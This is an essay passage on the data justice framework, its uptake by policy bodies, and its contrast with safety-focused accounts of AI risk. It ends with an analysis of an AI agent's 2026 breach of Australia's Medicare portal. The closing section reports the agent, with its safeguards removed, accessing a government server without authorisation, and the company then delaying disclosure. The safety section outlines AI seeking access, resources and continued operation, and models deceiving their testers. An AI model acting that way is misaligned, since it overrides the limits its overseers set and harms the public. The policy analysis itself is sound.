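The benchmarks turn a general worry into terms that could be written into a contract, which the pillars alone would not do. They include no rule for what to do when the terms conflict. If many migrants withdraw their records, for example, contestability has worked as intended, but the model gets worse for migrants. The study also sets no figure for how much public benefit is enough. It argues that a trust is worth little without clear public goals, and that large technology companies elsewhere have used the idea to gain control over data of public value. The outcome therefore depends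 on whether anyone has the power to refuse the company, and the benchmarks cannot give anyone that power.

### The phrase without the framework

NGOs and think tanks have adopted the term more readily than Taylor's version of it. Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, is the clearest case. Its paper *Embodied data and just AI* credits the concept with allowing its researchers to speak about complex harms, such as the taking of Indigenous knowledge and the misrepresentation of African people. The organisation also convened a session on putting data justice into practice at the 2022 Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting. The session description, reproduced in Tennison's *IGF 2022 How can data justice be realised practically?* (2022), refers to equity in people's "presence" and representation in data, which is close to Taylor's definition.

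Research ICT Africa's more recent work has moved away from both the phrase "data justice" and Taylor's framework. Chetty and Sey, in *RIA Just AI Framework of Inquiry*, set out an African-centred basis for AI governance. *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) mentions neither Taylor nor data justice. It proposes that African countries treat an algorithm's decisions on welfare, policing or credit as "administrative action", so that existing legal standards of reasonableness and fair procedure apply to them. It would also give citizen-led oversight councils legal authority to suspend a harmful system and order a redesign, and it calls for communal data trusts and publicly useful computing hubs in the region.

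Much of the Just AI framework would satisfy Taylor's benchmarks, but it could have come from administrative law and Ubuntu instead. The visible connection to her work is through the people involved. Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa co-led GPAI's work on data justice, and Araba Sey advised the Turing project before writing the framework with Pria Chetty.

In 2024 T20 Brasil, the forum of think tanks that advised the G20 during Brazil's presidency, also published a brief calling for a "data justice approach" to AI. The brief argues that governments protect civil rights such as privacy while neglecting economic and social ones such as education and health care. Its proposals include coordinated antitrust action, compulsory data sharing and measures that favour excluded groups.

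Taylor made a similar complaint in her 2017 article, but the brief doesn't cite it. The only work of hers it cites is a 2022 paper on data markets, when it questions the line between personal and non-personal data. The brief's account of data justice relies on the GPAI policy brief, so the idea reached the G20's advisers through the part of the field most concerned with economics.

### Who would make the benchmarks count?

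The benchmarks article appeared in *Dialogues on Digital Society* alongside responses from other scholars. Two of the responses came from scholars who work on data justice. They doubted that the benchmarks would change much without some other source of power, though they did not dispute the benchmarks themselves.

Dencik (2025), in *What role can governance play in data justice?*, calls the benchmarks an ambitious and important vision. She worries that powerful interests want AI to develop without restraint and have pushed governance aside, especially governance that would let people resist or refuse. She thinks benchmarks "can only garner real meaning" if they connect to political mobilisation, which continues her argument that people should confront data systems together. In the kidney case, patients' groups and health workers would have to make the licence politically damaging before the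 trust's managers had a reason to turn down the company's money.

Taylor and her co-authors had already granted part of this when they wrote that contestability is "a question of power, not design". The benchmarks may also help people mobilise. A patients' group that demands free use of the model and a right to suspend the licence is more likely to win something than one that simply demands justice. But Dencik is right that a list of good demands will not create such a group.

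The article aims to redistribute the power to govern to the people affected. In *Governing AI and the democratisation of governance*, Hintz (2025) asks how they would get a say, and thinks the process needs more explanation. He draws on the Cardiff lab's research into citizen juries and similar exercises in the UK, in which a small group of members of the public learns about an issue and discusses it. The researchers found that people without expertise could discuss complex questions about data and AI in enough depth to produce policy recommendations. Some of these recommendations directly affected policy, and participants often found the experience empowering.

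However, the juries usually did not give citizens the power to decide. Organisers also had considerable freedom to frame the discussion, and could steer it towards accepting a use of data. For example, if the health trust asked a jury which safeguards the kidney licence needed, the jurors might answer well without considering whether to grant the licence.

Hintz's evidence helps Taylor by answering the objection that ordinary people cannot judge such technical matters, but it also suggests that the difficulty lies in what officials do with the juries' conclusions. He recommends combining juries with community activism and established NGOs, and cites cases in which campaigners influenced whether governments kept or dropped an AI system. The oversight councils that Research ICT Africa wants would go further, since they could suspend a system themselves, but they are still a proposal.

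Taylor and her co-authors replied in September 2025 with *Governing AI (also) means governing markets, institutions and people*. They ask whether the "AI wars" have overtaken data governance, and discuss the case for resisting the capture of data governance and challenging its present limits. The original paper was called *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data*. The new title adds markets, institutions and people, which suggests that they accept much of the criticism.

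### Vocabulary, advice and binding decisions

Plenty of evidence shows that data justice has influenced how policy bodies and NGOs talk. GPAI, T20 Brasil and Research ICT Africa have used the phrase to argue that privacy law is not enough, and Dencik regards the concerns behind it as mainstream. Taylor shares credit for this influence with the Cardiff lab and others, because most of these organisations adopted the phrase without the pillars of her framework.

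Her influence on commissioned advice is easier to trace. A European Parliament panel commissioned a study from her team, which set out her pillars and benchmarks in full. Boucher (2022) then publicised the study on the Parliament's research blog in *STOA study on data governance through a data justice perspective*, and the NGO Open Future also publicised it. The Turing guides include her pillars too, but only as background to their own.

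The evidence that the concept has influenced binding decisions is much weaker. Neither the Turing project nor the published exchange over the benchmarks identifies a law, court ruling or regulator's order that rests on Taylor's framework. The closest candidate is the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which bans software that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. That is close to the STOA study's position, but the EU's data protection authorities had already called for a ban on most emotion recognition in 2021, a year before the study appeared. The Act's ban also doesn't cover migrants at a border, who were among the study's examples of people unable to step back.

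## Data justice compared with safety-focused accounts of AI risk

Taylor does not seem to have published anything of length on AI safety, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) or the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity. Any contrast between her framework and safety-focused accounts of AI risk is therefore an inference from her work on other subjects. *Can AI governance be progressive?* (Taylor, 2023) comes fairly close, as it examines "responsibility" as an ideal that joins accountability and transparency to the aim of doing good with AI. The chapter's subtitle lists group interests, group privacy and abnormal justice, so even here her subject is what AI does to groups and who answers for it.

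Safety-focused accounts start from systems that escape control, act against their makers' intentions or enable catastrophic misuse. In May 2023, AI professors and company executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that says reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The safety-focused case is that companies train AI systems instead of programming their behaviour line by line, so a system may learn a goal that differs from the one they intended. Whatever the goal, having more access, having more resources and staying switched on usually help to achieve it. A system that could pursue these advantages faster than people can respond might do irreversible damage. In a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, an NGO that studies automated decisions, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025)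 disagree with this view's emphasis but summarise it fairly. Its supporters believe that human extinction or subjugation would dwarf every other problem, and that people must prevent it because they could not react in time. Such a catastrophe would harm the poor and the undocumented along with everyone else, and could destroy the courts and public debates that people need to correct an injustice.

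Someone applying Taylor's framework would start with the people who own and use AI systems, and ask who holds power over data and AI, who is exposed to the results, and who can object. These questions would remain even if engineers completely solved alignment. A perfectly obedient AI system would only make the one-sided hunt for welfare fraud in the SyRI example more thorough. Better control over a system gives more power to whoever controls it, and safety research as such doesn't determine who that should be.

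### Institutions or the systems themselves

The two sides disagree most clearly about the source of the danger. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) responded to the extinction statement from a position close to Taylor's, arguing that the risk comes from the people in a position to control AI, not directly from AI, as MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk* summarises it. If they are right, limiting the power of a few companies would deal with much of the existential risk as well as the everyday injustice.

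Their argument depends on those people really being in control. A public data trust could meet all of Taylor's requirements for an institution, train an AI agent for a good purpose, and still find that the agent had done something no trustee or patient wanted. Good institutions would make people more likely to notice and admit this, but would not by themselves be enough to explain the behaviour or stop it from happening again.

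Safety researchers also write about human power. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a comparison of research on AI ethics and AI safety, includes AI-assisted coups among the risks that safety papers discuss. But safety researchers tend to discuss power through extreme cases, while Taylor finds it in ordinary ones, such as a school that makes parents use WhatsApp.

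### Present harms and possible catastrophes

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan also objected that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. In 2023 the pandemic was still going on, and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They wrote that if the executives who signed the statement thought current AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. This is a good challenge to the executives, but it is weaker against the professors, who had no data centres to shut down. It also doesn't answer the claim that some precautions take years to prepare.

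Other critics doubted that a catastrophe was possible at all. An essay in Undark saw "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word to an AI that could form a hostile intent or get around every effort to contain it. Events in 2026 have made that confidence harder to sustain, since AI agents have now broken into systems that nobody authorised them to enter. (That is still a long way from extinction.)

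Taylor's framework does not require putting present harms first. She herself warns that a welcome technology may later be turned against its users. But her method is hard to apply to future harms because it relies on "moments of truth" that people have already lived through. People cannot describe in an interview a catastrophe that has not happened, so fieldwork would come too late for a harm that gives no warning.

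Some writers try to avoid choosing between the two accounts. Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously, but they think "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" receive outsized attention while highly capable models already need urgent governance. From the safety side, Brauner and Chan, then doctoral students working on AI safety, argued in TIME that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. This is plausible for some measures, such as a law that lets outsiders inspect hiring models, because the inspectors it creates might later examine more dangerous systems. It is less plausible for others, since making a hiring model fair to women would do little to keep a different model from deceiving its testers.

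### Who counts as an expert

The extinction statement got its authority from its signatories, more than 100 of them professors of AI. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan were suspicious of the executives who signed it, who wanted to profit from bringing people fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". Tech Policy Press introduced a journal issue, with contributors including Burrell and Metcalf, that extends this suspicion to academic publishing. The introduction describes the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists as limiting what can appear in mainstream computer science publications. One paper in the issue examines how the AI safety community decides what counts as knowledge.

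This matters because experts have a say in the rules. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that in October 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and leading voice on existential risk, became chair of a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for AI. Taylor would also want the people whom AI systems affect to have a say. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics researchers frequently use participatory methods, in which those people help shape the work, and that safety researchers almost never do.

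Each side is right about different questions. A family that lost its benefits knows things about a welfare algorithm that its designers do not, but establishing whether a model conceals its reasoning during a test takes technical work. Technical skill gives nobody a special right to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for faster medical research. The Cardiff evidence on citizen juries suggests that members of the public could discuss that question competently.

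A few researchers already combine the two kinds of knowledge. The Future of Life Institute's profile *Marine Ragnet* describes a New York University researcher who has studied AI in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines. Ragnet reports that concentrated power and weak governance there let AI systems spread without meaningful oversight, and she treats this as a preview of the problems governments will face with far more powerful AI. Her conclusion would fit into Taylor's work, although she presents it as a contribution to existential safety.

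### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract from the harms AI does now. Roughly, they argue that present harms have a better claim to attention, so people should give the warnings less prominence. The Undark essay adds that AI companies have a motive to point to a hypothetical threat, because doing so costs them far less than fixing the damage they already cause.

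AI companies may have a motive to encourage fear of extinction, but a warning that benefits a company can still be true. The motive also doesn't fit everyone involved. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) names Nick Clegg among the critics of the existential risk narrative, along with the researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell. Clegg was for years a senior executive at Meta, which builds AI. If fear of extinction suits the industry, it is odd that one of its leading spokesmen played it down.

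Swoboda and colleagues wrote their paper because sceptics had made their case mostly in the media, and philosophers had seldom examined it rigorously. They reconstruct and assess the Distraction Argument, the Argument from Human Frailty, and Checkpoints for Intervention, which concerns the chances people would have to step in before a disaster. Setting out the Distraction Argument in steps is useful even for someone who accepts its conclusion, because the first step is a claim about how people behave that researchers can test.

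In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then measured how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about existential risk but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential risk, whichever headlines they had read.

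This is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry. Hoes limited the claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The participants read a few headlines rather than years of coverage, and they had no budget to divide. Parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money, so they could face a trade-off even if readers don't.

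Loi and colleagues see signs of displacement in how organisations allocate resources, and cite OpenAI's grants for technical research on aligning superhuman systems. The grants show what OpenAI wants to fund, but they would be evidence of displacement only if the money would otherwise have gone to something like Taylor's fieldwork, which seems unlikely for an AI company.

### What the two kinds of research share

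Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh published the broadest comparison of the two literatures in March 2026. They collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They used software to compare the vocabulary of the titles and abstracts. One of them then read the titles and abstracts of all 3,550 papers, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy.

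Ethics papers concentrated on discrimination and were almost alone in discussing data collection without consent, the lack of any way to appeal automated decisions, and the management of workers by algorithm. Safety papers were almost alone in discussing AI systems that improve themselves, collusion between agents, and models whose written reasoning does not match how they reach their answers. Both groups wanted AI systems to be explainable, ethics researchers mainly so that someone could be held accountable after a failure, and safety researchers so that the failure could be prevented.

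The two groups also shared many concerns, such as unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and secrecy about training data. The two sets of abstracts have grown closer in meaning over the years, by a statistical measure, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. The authors caution that this may partly reflect researchers using the same AI tools to write.

They recommend that ethics and safety researchers work on "bridging problems", which both groups have reason to solve, without first agreeing on philosophy. Training data is the most relevant example for Taylor's work. Ethics researchers want to know where data came from so that they can hold someone responsible for it, while safety researchers want to know what a model has memorised and how well it will handle new cases. For a model trained on patients' health records, a proper account of the data would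 help a patients' group to object and a safety team to test the model.

The study is only indirect evidence about data justice. Its ethics papers come from two conferences, so it leaves out journals such as *Dialogues on Digital Society*, where Taylor and her colleagues published their benchmarks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also set aside conflicts that one side can win only if the other loses, and they admit that this may lead them to underestimate the value of confrontation. The omission is serious for anyone who shares Dencik's view of governance, because a campaigner who wants a company not to build a system at all has no problem in common with an engineer who wants to build it safely.

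### The Medicare breach

A breach in Australia is a good test of both framings. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. OpenAI had set an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to run its instructions on the Medicare server without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

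OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, opened it the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. The company apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

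The following analysis is this report's own application of the two framings to the case, not a view that Taylor or the safety researchers have expressed.

Someone using Taylor's framework would look first at how long Australians went uninformed. For nearly twelve weeks, they could not object to what had happened because only OpenAI was in a position to tell them, and its security team knew for at least the last four of those weeks. OpenAI also investigated itself, so the first reassurance about patients' records came from the company. Australians had no say in which safeguards a company in San Francisco removed from an agent that could reach their public services, and they can't easily avoid those services. The government should also explain why it ran a portal with a serious flaw and left the warning unread for a day and a half.

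However, Taylor's pillars were designed for harms that work through data about people. If OpenAI is right about the records, the agent made no patient visible, and nobody sold anything or treated anyone unfairly on the basis of data. The breach might seem minor if judged by the pillars alone. The pillars also do little to explain why an agent with a dull research task began breaking into a server. A publicly owned agent working for a patients' cooperative might have done the same.

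A safety researcher would begin with that behaviour. Nothing in the published account suggests that anyone told the agent to break in, and when it couldn't access one agency's data, it went on to another's. The researcher would ask why an agent without normal safeguards could reach live government websites, and why nobody noticed at the time. The small amount of damage would not be very reassuring, because a more capable agent that behaved the same way might reach a hospital or a power grid and hide what it had done. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reasons similarly in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), where he calls the direct implications minor but warns that there might be more serious ones in other areas.

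A purely technical account of the breach would miss the four weeks between OpenAI documenting it and emailing the government concerned. No agent was out of control during that time. People at the company knew about the breach and had not yet reported it, and better monitoring of agents would only have let them know sooner. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk also want companies to report incidents promptly, so this is a gap in the technical research more than in the safety position as a whole.

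The Australian government's plans draw on both framings. In November it announced an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to quickly notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, one of which suggests a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm. A safety researcher would welcome the checks, and Taylor's framework supports the duty to notify, though it would also require a way for the public to learn of an incident and contest the response. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review recommends only that officials consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour, and sets no rule or starting date.
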